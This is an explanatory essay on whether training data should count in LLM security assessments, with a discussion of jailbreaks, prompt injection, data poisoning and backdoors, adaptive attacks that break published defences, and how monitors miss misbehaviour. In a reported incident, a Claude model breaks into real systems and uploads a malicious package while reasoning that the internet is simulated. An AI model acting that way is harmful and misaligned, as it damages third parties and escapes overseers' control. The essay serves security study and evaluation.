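# Should the training data behind an LLM's policy be part of assessing its security?

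## What a security assessment covers, and what policy data are

A large language model (LLM) first learns from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. This training enables it to write nearly anything, including things its developer does not want. Developers therefore write a policy, a set of rules for what the model should do, refuse or protect, and train the model further to follow it. The datasets for this further training are the policy data. They contain example answers, rankings of answers, scoring programs, and labelled texts for filters that run alongside the model.

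A security assessment is a judgement of how well a model, or a system built on it, resists misuse and tampering, given a stated use and a stated attacker. The evidence usually comes from behavioural tests, in which an assessor gives the model inputs and judges its outputs. People disagree about whether the policy data should count as well. The question matters in practice because an assessor needs only access to the model to run behavioural tests, but needs the developer's records to examine the data.

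What a security assessment covers depends largely on which attacker the assessor is considering. A user may try to talk the model into breaking its safety rules (a jailbreak) or revealing its confidential instructions, and an outsider may hide instructions in a web page that the model will read (a prompt injection). *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, treats all three as breaches of a single policy about whose instructions count. These attacks target a finished model, whereas someone who tampers with the training data acts earlier and may leave a model that still behaves well on every ordinary input.

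### From a written rule to trained behaviour

OpenAI publishes its policy as a document called the Model Spec. The chain of command is central to it, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Under the 27 October version (OpenAI, 2025), the model should obey users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps as far as it safely can.

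Developers must define such a rule exactly before they can train a model on it. Guo and colleagues rank instructions by source, with system messages from the model's provider first, then instructions from the application developer, the user, and the output of tools such as a search engine. They start with all possible responses and go down the ranking. At each level, they keep only the responses that the instructions allow, unless this would leave none, in which case they ignore that level's instructions. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN, they remove every response that contains it. A user's demand for the PIN then has no effect, but the user can still get a reply in French because the remaining responses include some in French.

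Policy data mostly enter in post-training, the stages that follow general text prediction. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. For the PIN rule, an example might pair the system message and the user's demand with a short refusal. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, a Huawei preprint, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 2,500 plainly unsafe requests and 2,500 that sound sensitive but are harmless, to teach the model to refuse the first group and answer the second. Developers can also use the policy's own text at this stage. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) had the model reason over the written specifications during fine-tuning.

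Preference data pair two answers to the same prompt and mark one as better. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example for the same ranking rule. The system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML text tags, which mark where a piece of text starts and stops. The user's message tells the model to swap upper and lower case throughout the system message. The preferred answer is the user's sentence, unaltered, between two tags. The rejected answer is "eNCODE THE USER MESSAGE INSIDE TEXT xml TAGS." A short program computes each answer, and no person ranks them. If the two instructions trade places, the ranking reverses. The team built 9,544 pairs this way.

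To train on the pairs they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

−log σ( β [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability assigned by a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it was before this stage. In this literature "policy" usually means the model π itself, not the developer's rules. The number β controls how far the model may move from the reference copy; Chen and colleagues set it to 0.1. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the model and its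 copy assign the same probabilities, so the bracket is zero, σ gives one half, and the loss is about 0.69. If training triples the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected one to a third, the loss falls to about 0.59.

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. If both answers give away the PIN and a labeller marks the more courteous one as better, training favours the courteous answer over the curt one, and the loss falls just as it would for a good pair. This limitation applies to rankings in general. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so a ranking cannot record that both answers are unacceptable. An auditor who checks only whether labellers picked the better answer will therefore pass the pair.

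In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of training on fixed ones. Those answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a second network trained on preference pairs, so flaws in the pairs can carry over into the scores. The reward can also follow the policy more closely. Yuan and colleagues, for example, penalised unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewarded helpfulness.

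Guo and colleagues used an automatic checker instead. A language model first drafted tasks, each with a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a conflicting message, and a small Python program that decides whether a response passes. The team tested each program on sample responses and then reviewed the tasks by hand, because the automatic tests could not guarantee that a program was fully correct. During training, an attacking model filled the slot. It had a fixed number of tries and revised its message after each result. The model under training then answered several times, and the program scored the answers. Policy data of this kind consist largely of software, and the hostile messages do not exist until training runs. An auditor who asks for "the dataset" could receive every task and checker and still not know which hostile messages the model saw in training, unless the developer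 kept logs.

Filters are separate models that read a user's request or the main model's answer and flag what the policy forbids. Developers usually train them on texts labelled as allowed or forbidden. Those labels are also policy data, and errors in them weaken the whole system even where the main model's data are sound.

### What is publicly available

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of open datasets in this area, though it is already somewhat old. It catalogues 144 text datasets that appeared between June 2018 and 17 December 2024. It defines safety broadly, so 33 of the datasets concern social bias, and many of the others have little to do with attackers.

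Of the 144 datasets, 113 were only in English and 112 were only for evaluation. Just six consisted of good example conversations made specifically for training, and ten were in a mixed group that includes data for building moderation filters, such as ToxicChat. The public record up to the end of 2024 therefore consists mostly of tests and contains little information about what developers trained on.

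Newer datasets also draw on older ones. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from earlier datasets, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023. One small test set, QHarm, comes entirely from Anthropic's harmlessness data, part of a collection that outside researchers have since audited. Reuse saves work, but it can spread mistakes from one dataset to another and makes it more likely that a model is tested on something close to its training data.

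Röttger and colleagues also looked at 29 model releases that ranked high on a public leaderboard in July 2024. Sixteen reported safety results, and eleven of those relied on undisclosed test data, so secrecy affects behavioural evidence as well as training data. They did not judge the quality of any dataset. Their count of training sets is also out of date, since OpenAI released the IH-Challenge tasks and checkers in March 2026, and Chen and colleagues trained on part of HieraSuite, a 2026 collection from NVIDIA.

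### What a behavioural test measures

The standard result of a security test is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. An assessor runs a set of attacks and has a judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, label each response. Wang and colleagues used a guard model that labels answers as safe, controversial or unsafe, and counted the last two as successes. By that measure, the open model Qwen3-8B, before any extra training, failed on about 34% of one test set, 65% of another and 77% of a third. The rate means little when quoted alone because it depends on the attacks and the judge as well as the model.

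Whether success is counted per task or per attempt matters as much. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 people to attack OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and other versions of it, let them refine their attempts, and paid bounties for success. The attackers succeeded against GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of tasks but only 1.5% of individual attempts, averaging about 33 attempts per task. The per-task rate is a better guide to the risk for a service that lets anyone retry without limit, while the per-attempt rate is more relevant to a service that locks an account after a few failures.

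The result of an assessment also depends on whether the assessor tests a model alone or a system. Attackers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks against the version trained on IH-Challenge, and on 7.1% once a monitor checked its answers. The monitor was the same model with a prompt telling it to judge, so it needed no policy data of its own. The result also depends on the attacker's effort. When the team trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of the hardened one, the attacker's success rate started low and rose as it learned.

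A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so assessors also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. When Guo and colleagues left out the training tasks meant to discourage over-refusal, average robustness rose from 0.941 to 0.957, but helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Wang and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts. After fine-tuning on their 5,000 safety examples, Qwen3-8B refused 6% of these prompts instead of 4%, while its failure rate on the first attack set fell from 34% to 23%. The two-point rise in refusals amounts to five prompts from a single training run, so its direction is more informative than its size.

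### Poisoning, and what a data audit can examine

Poisoning means putting chosen examples into training data to change the trained model. *Development-time threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists several ways to do this. An attacker may alter data in storage, in transit or at a supplier, or add examples through ordinary use of a product whose logs later become training data. An insider can do several of these at once.

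OWASP distinguishes sabotage, which degrades behaviour on regular inputs, from a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In its example, an attacker trains a weapon's camera system to mistake houses for fighter planes. A good test set may expose this error, but not if the error occurs only for houses with a white cross on the door and the test set has none. In a language model, the trigger could be a phrase or unusual formatting. People can't spot a backdoor by looking at the model's parameters, and ordinary tests use ordinary inputs, which may not contain the trigger. Researchers have planted backdoors themselves to study how often better tests find them.

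A data audit examines a dataset's origin, integrity and content. Auditors trace origin through provenance, the record of where the data came from and who changed them. To check integrity, they compute a fingerprint, or hash, which changes if the data change, and compare it with a stored one. For the tag-and-case pairs, an auditor could establish which program produced them and whether the file used in training matches the one the team approved. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the file since the stored fingerprint was taken, but not whether the original data were good.

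A quality review checks labels, coverage, consistency and fit with the policy. Here the auditor would check whether each small program does what its instruction specifies, and would note that every pair is in English and contains a conflict, always between a system message and a user message. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on conflicts alone is not enough.

Security reviewers look for signs of attack, such as a cluster of pairs that share a strange phrase and have reversed labels, and for ways an attacker could have contributed data. OWASP warns that standard quality checks help somewhat but are not enough, because a deliberate change can look well-formed. Statistical searches for unusual examples can discard rare but valid data, and they can miss poison designed to blend in.

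The assessor then decides separately how to use the findings. Suppose a model passes every behavioural test, but an audit finds that a contractor delivered a tenth of the preference labels with no record of who made them. If the audit is part of the verdict, the model gets a lower security rating. If it is a diagnostic aid, the assessor writes more tests around the rules those labels taught and bases the rating on the results. If it is a separate compliance check, the audit records a documentation failure that the developer must correct, and the security rating does not change.

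## The case for including the data in the assessment

In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) come close to saying that a security assessment should include the training data. They propose separate audits of the company that builds an LLM, of the model, and of each application that uses it. The model audit covers performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. They say it should also review the training datasets, because gaps and biases in them produce models that do poorly on other data. They were writing about pre-trained models, whose training text is so large that they call examining it expensive and technically difficult, and they caution against expecting too much from a dataset audit. Policy datasets can be far smaller. Chen and colleagues built one with 9,544 tag-and-case pairs, which one person could read in about 160 hours at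 a minute per pair.

Others want access to the data to check a company's claims or secure its supply chain. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing a system from outside and take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second level they see subsets of the training data, and at the third they see all of it, along with much else. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) calls for strict reviews of data suppliers and a certification system for the data supply chain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers log the sources, processing and approvals for each part of the training data.

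None of these works tests whether a data audit improves a security verdict. The case rests on five arguments, each with at least one empirical premise. All five assume that policy data make a material difference to security, and Arazzi, Kembu and Nocera (2026) measure this difference in one case in *SecureBreak*. They collected answers from seven small open models to 100 harmful questions. Two annotators labelled the answers safe or unsafe by hand, and the team kept only the 3,059 labels with high agreement. Mistral-7B, an open model, classified 62.8% of the evaluation answers correctly before training on this dataset and 83.2% afterwards. About 60.5% of the dataset is safe, so if the evaluation answers had the same mix, a filter that labelled every answer safe would have done nearly as well as Mistral-7B did before training.

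Arazzi and colleagues conclude that carefully collected datasets can play a central role in LLM security. But they compared training on this dataset with no such training, so a carelessly labelled set of the same size might have done as well. Only experiments that vary nothing but the curation can settle that. They also don't ask for data audits.

### Tests cover only some inputs

An attacker can send any input, while a behavioural test tries only a few hundred or a few thousand. How far the results carry over to untested inputs is an empirical question, and three papers give reasons for doubt. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) describes the usual safety test sets as small, inconsistently chosen and low in variety. *aiXamine* (2025), which reports automated tests of open and proprietary models, warns that public test sets can lead developers to make fixes that raise the score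 without making the model more robust. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) adds that developers may train away bad behaviour only in the contexts where testers already look, and concludes that behavioural tests alone cannot give assurance.

That conclusion supports looking beyond behaviour, but it does not yet favour looking at data. In that passage, Anwar and colleagues turn to tools for interpreting a model's internal workings. The argument favours data only if auditing the data yields information about inputs that nobody has tested, and this premise is also empirical.

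The most straightforward reason to include the training data is that it may overlap with the test data. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) traced by hand the datasets and models behind 15 model families and found that the open model OLMo 3 had trained on prompts from AGIEval, a benchmark its developers also used to test it. AGIEval is not a security test, but the same overlap would undermine one. If an auditor finds a test's attacks in the policy's training data, a low success rate for those attacks is poor evidence that new ones would also fail.

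### Explaining a failure

When a model fails a test, the cause may lie in the base model, the policy data, the training method or the surrounding system, and each needs a different fix. Examining the data can sometimes identify the cause. Hong and colleagues recount how Anthropic found an early version of Claude 4 repeating falsehoods that Claude 3 had invented. The company traced them to Claude 3 text that it had accidentally scraped from the web and used in training. The falsehoods would have looked like ordinary errors to anyone who saw only the outputs.

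*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) gives a less obvious example, involving instruction-following data. Depending on the examples, such data can reinforce the identity the model learned in safety training or give it a new identity that weakens its safety. Reward models often failed to distinguish the two, and gave lower scores to reformatted data that improved safety than to the original data. An auditor who used those scores to measure quality would therefore rank the safer data lower.

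The argument also depends on auditors being able to find the responsible examples. Training-data attribution methods estimate which examples produced a given output. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues judged that most of these methods did not scale and often missed relevant examples. They knew of none with a sound theoretical basis for reinforcement learning, a serious gap because developers use policy data in reinforcement learning. The tools they describe for auditing whole datasets could count how often a piece of text occurred but lacked a way to search by meaning.

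Progress since then has been partial. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, surveyed 95 publications and still call the life cycle of training data opaque. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) introduces a test of whether a model learned from a particular dataset, based on how closely the model's output resembles the dataset in meaning and wording. The test gives weaker evidence when the dataset was a small part of a larger mix, as a bad batch of preference labels might be.

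### Gaps as predictions

If the policy data contain no examples of some kind of attack, the model may fail against it, and an auditor could predict this before anyone tries. This depends on two empirical premises, that models resist unfamiliar attacks less well than familiar ones and that the auditor can tell which gaps matter. Some support comes from a 2023 finding, cited by Anwar and colleagues, that GPT-4 behaved unsafely more often in languages with little available training text. An attacker could exploit this weakness by translating a request, without tampering with the training. An auditor who saw mostly English safety examples would have had good reason to test other languages. However, the finding concerns GPT-4's behaviour, so attributing it to a gap in the policy data is an inference.

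A hypothetical example shows what knowing the training data adds to a score. Two models each fail on 10 of 500 attack attempts, an attack success rate of 2%, so the scores give no reason to prefer either model. With 500 attempts, sampling error alone means that either model's true rate on this mix of attacks could be from about 1% to 4%. Model A's developer trained it against six styles of attack: role-play, false claims of authority, translation, encoded text, requests spread over several messages, and instructions hidden in documents. Model B's developer trained it only against role-play.

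The assessor then compares the training data with the test. Suppose that 480 of the attempts were role-play, the style B trained on, that 20 came from the other five styles, and that all ten of B's failures were among those 20. B fails half the time on styles it did not train on, and its overall failure rate is only 2% mostly because so much of the test was role-play. A breakdown of results by style would show this without access to the training data, but 20 attempts is a small sample, and a tester might have included none from those styles. With the data, the assessor can see which styles are missing from B's training and test those next.

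Now suppose the test spread its attempts evenly over the six styles. More than 400 of the attempts on B then used styles absent from its training, and at most ten of those succeeded. This is good evidence that what B learned from role-play carries over to other attacks. The test provides no such evidence for A, because A's training included every style in the test. B's narrower dataset now counts in its favour, and the assessor should next test both models on a style absent from both training sets.

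Counting styles would be a poor audit because A's six styles might have only ten examples each, or wrong labels. The data help when the assessor reads them alongside the test. In the first case, an assessor who considers the data when reaching a verdict would lower B's rating for the known gap without waiting for more tests.

Two models that look equally safe can respond differently when an attacker or careless customer trains them further. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) produced such a pair in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They trained versions of Llama-2-7B on 5,000 safety examples each. One version received the examples most similar to the data of a later training task, and another received the least similar. At first, 7.0% of the first model's test answers were unsafe, and 6.7% of the second's. The team then trained both on Alpaca, a harmless instruction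 dataset, with some safety examples mixed in as a defence. The share of unsafe answers rose to 27.7% for the first model and 17.3% for the second.

This difference did not show in the initial scores, but it did show in a comparison of the datasets. When the later data were openly harmful and the team used no defence, however, the ordering reversed, with 67.0% for the first model and 69.7% for the second. An auditor would also need to know what data customers will train the model on, since the result depended on similarity to that data. Hsiung and colleagues advise developers to keep safety data private, because an attacker could design training tasks to resemble them. That is a reason to audit the data in confidence rather than publish them.

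*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) tests coverage of attack styles more directly, but gives the argument less support. Training on known attacks cut the success of unseen jailbreak methods by between 10% and 30%. A variety of styles and topics helped but was "not fundamental", and each model had its own weaknesses. A list of the attack styles missing from the training data would therefore predict a model's failures only loosely.

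### Early repair and shared faults

A developer can correct a wrong label with a single edit before training. After training, someone must notice the fault, retrain the model and repeat the tests, and people who have already downloaded the model may keep the faulty version. Repair can also fail. Anwar and colleagues knew of no technique for removing unknown backdoors.

The cost argument is weaker for known faults. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* puts the computing cost of its repairs at $3 to $20 per model, probably less than an auditor would charge for an hour, although the training was less effective on some models. Whether early repair is cheaper overall has to be tested, with the price of the audit included. The argument also applies more to developers than to outside assessors, who often see a model only after training, when it is too late for a cheap early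 repair.

Röttger and colleagues found reuse among safety datasets, which strengthens the case for early checks, because a fault in a shared dataset can reach every model trained on it, and one audit could protect many developers. Hong and colleagues recorded 2,778 dependencies among models, datasets, benchmarks and websites, with some sources up to nine steps away from the finished model. OLMo 3's developers avoided directly using Meta's Llama models because of the licence, but they still trained on some prompts that a Llama model had rewritten, because a dataset they used had taken those prompts from another dataset. A security fault could reach a careful developer the same way.

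The case for including the data depends on how often faults in it carry over into the LLM's policy. Hong and colleagues counted the routes from data to policy but did not measure what passed along them. The falsehoods in Claude 4 are one documented case of faults carrying over.

Using the same data for training and testing can also hide a fault. Question-and-answer pairs from the TheoremQA benchmark appeared in both the training and the evaluation of three of the model families. If one safety dataset supplied both the training labels and the answer key for a test, the model would learn the wrong behaviour from a mistake in the dataset, and the test would then mark that behaviour as correct.

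### When a labelling error becomes a weakness

An attacker can exploit an error in the data even if nobody planted it. The gaps and biases that Mökander and colleagues want auditors to look for can therefore be relevant to security, even though they usually arise without any attack. This is a reply to critics who accept much of the argument so far but say that it concerns quality, while a security assessment concerns attackers.

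Suppose a company's policy allows its model to reveal account details only after a verified login. Labellers review sample conversations in which everyone who claims to be support staff really is. In good faith, they overlook the login rule and mark answers that reveal the details as correct. The model learns to reveal account details to anyone who claims to be support staff, including an attacker. This resembles a backdoor, except that the attacker discovers the trigger instead of planting it.

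The mistake became a weakness because it was consistent enough for the model to learn as a rule, an attacker could easily produce the input, and the resulting behaviour was useful to the attacker. If 2% of the labels in a dataset are wrong at random, the model may do slightly worse everywhere without offering an attacker a clear target. If the wrong 2% all concern people who claim to be staff, the error rate is the same, but anyone who makes the claim can get the account details. A quality review that reports only the error rate cannot distinguish these cases. Turning that rate directly into a security rating would also penalise many harmless mistakes, so the critic's distinction is still partly valid.

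Labellers can also agree on a label that is wrong. The two SecureBreak annotators reached an average kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They judged 198 of the 484 answers in the expert advice category unsafe, and medical treatment was a common subject. There is no sign that they misjudged these answers. But if both annotators lacked the medical knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer, they would agree that it was safe. A filter trained on their labels would learn to pass such answers, and a test that used the same labels would count this as a success. An attacker could then get harmful instructions by asking a medical question. To find this fault in the data, the auditor would need a reviewer with medical training.

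## The case for judging the model by its behaviour alone

On this view, security is a property of the deployed system, and the system's training history should not affect its rating. For example, an attacker who poses as support staff gets a customer's account details only if the system discloses them. A model that learned the wrong rule can't disclose them if the application gives it no access to account records, and correct training labels don't protect the customer if the model discloses the details anyway.

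If two models give the same responses, with the same probabilities, to every possible input, then any attack that only involves sending inputs works equally well on both, whatever data they were trained on. Attackers who can train a model further may still find a difference. Hsiung and colleagues' two versions of Llama-2-7B looked about equally safe before further training, but not after it. An assessor who judges by behaviour can treat further training as another attack and test the model after carrying it out. In practice, assessors see only a small part of what a model does, so the dispute is over whether training data or more testing is the better guide to the rest.

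### From data to behaviour

Nobody can reliably calculate a model's behaviour from its training data. The effect of an example depends on the base model, the training method and the other examples. Editing the finished model's parameters can also change its behaviour without altering the data.

Even a developer with every training record may be unable to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated,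 despite clear evidence that it was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It searched its training data back to the Claude 4 series for the source of this behaviour and found no definitive root cause.

The search also showed that a training record can be a poor predictor of behaviour. A classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in 2.4% to 2.9% of the reinforcement learning episodes it checked for two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A later test, designed to provoke the behaviour, scored models from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5.1 had a median of 1, while Opus 4.6 was among the worst models, with medians of roughly 5 to 7. An auditor relying on the flagged episodes would have rated the two about the same. The comparison is rough because the models trained on different mixes of tasks.

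Supporters of data audits can cite the same investigation. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early training tasks meant to teach the model to stop at a legitimate obstacle and one without them. In tests before release, the version without the tasks did slightly worse, but within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found it more pleasant to use, so Anthropic released it. Later it trained a copy with more of these tasks, which averaged about 2.8 on the biased-reasoning test, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the problem. The omission was visible in the training record before release, while the tests had given only a faint sign of it. However, Anthropic knew about the omission and misjudged it, because at the time it had little evidence that the tasks helped and some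 weak evidence that they made the model lazy. An outside auditor would probably have judged no better, and Anthropic discovered the mistake only through further training and testing.

### What surrounds the model

Filters and permissions can change the risk as much as training does. Anthropic ran the records of three of the incidents through safeguards that are normally turned off for cybersecurity exercises. The filters that accompany its released models flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each record, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. Another safeguard, which checks each action before the model takes it, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of those of an internal research model. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. A rating based on Mythos 5's training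 data would be the same with or without these protections.

Some weaknesses appear only when a system's parts work together. Anthropic tried a monitor that reviews past activity and consists mainly of another Claude model with a prompt. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, which included claims that everything was simulated, the monitor flagged about half. Someone reviewing either model's training data probably wouldn't have predicted this, but testing the two together revealed it.

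The drawback of rating a whole system is that the rating no longer applies once someone changes the system. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, faced this problem in July 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested that Chinese open-weight model with no added filters, as someone running it on their own machines would have it, but tested American models with the filters that the public gets. It also warned that users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so the results show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

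### Attackers who adapt

A behavioural test is only as good as its attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which usually used a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted the attack to each defence. Their automated attackers used a lot of computing power to propose inputs, score the results and use the scores to propose better inputs. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break some of the defences by hand.

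The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. For one defence, MetaSecAlign, a model had been trained on examples of prompt injection. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on a fixed test, but the rate was 96% under an adaptive search. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded every time.

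These results strongly support one half of the behaviour-only position, that good training data do not make up for a model's failure under attack. Once an attack works 96% of the time, the defence has failed, however good the training examples were. The other half, that poor data should not count against a model that withstands attack, has less support because nobody can be sure that a model will continue to do so. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. Some doubt therefore remains even after a model survives a month of determined attack, and that doubt might reasonably grow if a tenth of the model's preference labels have no known author.

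Both sides can therefore cite the paper. Those who judge by behaviour point out that weak tests gave the wrong result and stronger tests corrected it, without anyone auditing a dataset. Those who want the data included point to Nasr and colleagues' explanation for the failure of MetaSecAlign and two similar defences, which is that training on a fixed set of attacks did not carry over to new ones. In earlier work on image recognition, training gave meaningful robustness only when it generated new attacks as it ran, and only against the kinds of attack it used. An assessor who knew how a developer had made its training attacks would have had a reason to distrust the 2%.

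That is a reason to test harder, but it would not have helped anyone choose among the 12 defences. Defences that relied on a carefully worded prompt, without training the model, were also broken, so the paper cannot show that knowledge of the data separates strong defences from weak ones. The attackers also had far more computing power than many real ones would. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure how hard it was to break.

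In another competition, described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people used prompt injections in over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models acting as agents. Every model failed at least once, but the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, while the reverse was not true. Behaviour alone was therefore enough to rank the models, although a test that failed any model hijacked even once would have failed all 13 and given a buyer no way to choose between them. No such ranking is permanent, since in February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique for finding jailbreaks that work generally against the best-defended systems.

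### Testing all six styles

The two models from the earlier example, one trained against six styles of attack and the other only against role-play, looked alike because nearly all the test attempts were role-play. Someone who judges by behaviour would say the remedy is a better test. The six styles are common knowledge, so the assessor can try all of them on both models without seeing any training data.

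Finding such weaknesses by testing need not take long. Attacks in the styles missing from Model B's training succeeded half the time. If each attempt is independent, the chance that ten attempts in one of those styles all fail is 1 in 1,024. Rarer weaknesses take more attempts to find. If an attack style succeeds 5% of the time, ten attempts would miss it about 60% of the time, but 83 attempts, a sixth of the original 500, would miss it less than 2% of the time. An assessor with a fixed budget who spent 160 hours reading the tag-and-case pairs would have 160 fewer hours for testing.

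The objection is that behavioural testing works only for styles the assessor thinks of. Mythos 5 did the most harm in a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution, a situation that Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included. Having the training data did not lead Anthropic to think of it either. Model A's data might suggest a test for Model B that the assessor had overlooked, but if an attack is missing from both datasets and from the assessor's list, reading the data will not reveal it unless the assessor recognises what is missing.

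Adaptive attacks also make an assessment depend less on the assessor's imagination, because a search can find methods that nobody listed in advance. One of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, MELON, relies on a check that is meant to be hidden from the attacker. The search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge, and the team recommends giving human testers details of every defence. The extra knowledge concerned the defence's design and code, so the result supports giving assessors documents but does not show that they need the training data.

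Assessors can also guard against overlap between training and test data by keeping their own tests private. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI found that the model matched American models about two months old on the developer's chosen benchmarks. On CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tests, it matched GPT-5, then about eight months old. CAISI did not need the training data to find this gap, although the developer's choice of benchmarks may explain part of it, and the tests measured ability rather than security.

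### One rating from two kinds of evidence

Suppose a regulator wants a single security rating that includes the data. Let D be an audit score between 0 and 1, A the attack success rate, and w the weight given to the data:

rating = wD + (1 − w)(1 − A)

Suppose Model C has excellent records (D = 0.95) but attacks on it succeed 30% of the time, while Model D has poor records (D = 0.50) and attacks succeed 5% of the time. If the weight on records, w, is 0.5, Model C scores higher, by 0.825 to 0.725. If w is 0.2, Model D scores higher, by 0.86 to 0.75. The order changes when w is about 0.36, and neither kind of evidence gives a reason to set w above or below that value.

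Real training-data records are hard to score. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company's statement that it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for its R1 series, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. The company added that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, a later model in that series, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. An assessor can learn something from both the company's statement and NIST's result, but no one could say how much the statement should raise or lower a security score.

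Combining behavioural results takes judgement too. To compare models' abilities, CAISI assumes that model i solves task j with probability σ(θ_i − δ_j), where θ_i is the model's ability, δ_j is the task's difficulty and σ is again the logistic function. It gave equal weight to each of five subject areas, a choice someone could dispute. But every result measures how well a model did a task, so CAISI can check the formula's predictions against new tasks. Researchers could justify a weight for an audit score in the same way, by collecting audits and attack results for many models and measuring how well the audit scores predicted the attack results.

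The objection applies to a combined score, and an assessor can avoid it by reporting on the training data separately. CAISI already reports different kinds of behaviour separately. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, yet the model never refused in ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. CAISI presents these results side by side and keeps both out of its index of ability, since an average would have hidden the contrast.

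A data score might also encourage box-ticking. A developer can complete every provenance form and balance every category of example without making its model harder to attack. The same objection applies to any fixed target, including a published test, which developers can train for. It applies least to adaptive attacks, which change when the defence changes.

### Who holds this view

Nasr and colleagues come close to stating this position when they write that what matters is how a defence stands up to the strongest possible attacker. But they are writing about how to test defences, and they do not argue that assessors should ignore training data.

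CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is an example of government practice that is consistent with judging a model by its behaviour alone, though it doesn't endorse that position. CAISI lists two sources, its own tests and the developer's published results. It doesn't mention inspecting the training data or give a reason for leaving it out. CAISI could download the model without the developer's help but may not have had access to the data, so the omission could equally be due to a lack of access or a matter of principle.

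UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out a general method in which developers state what their safeguards must prevent, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and justify the conclusion that all this is enough. The evidence it names is behavioural: attacks by human testers, fixed test sets and automated attacks. It says the list is not exhaustive, so a data audit could also count. It calls for reassessment because new jailbreaks can make an old result worthless.

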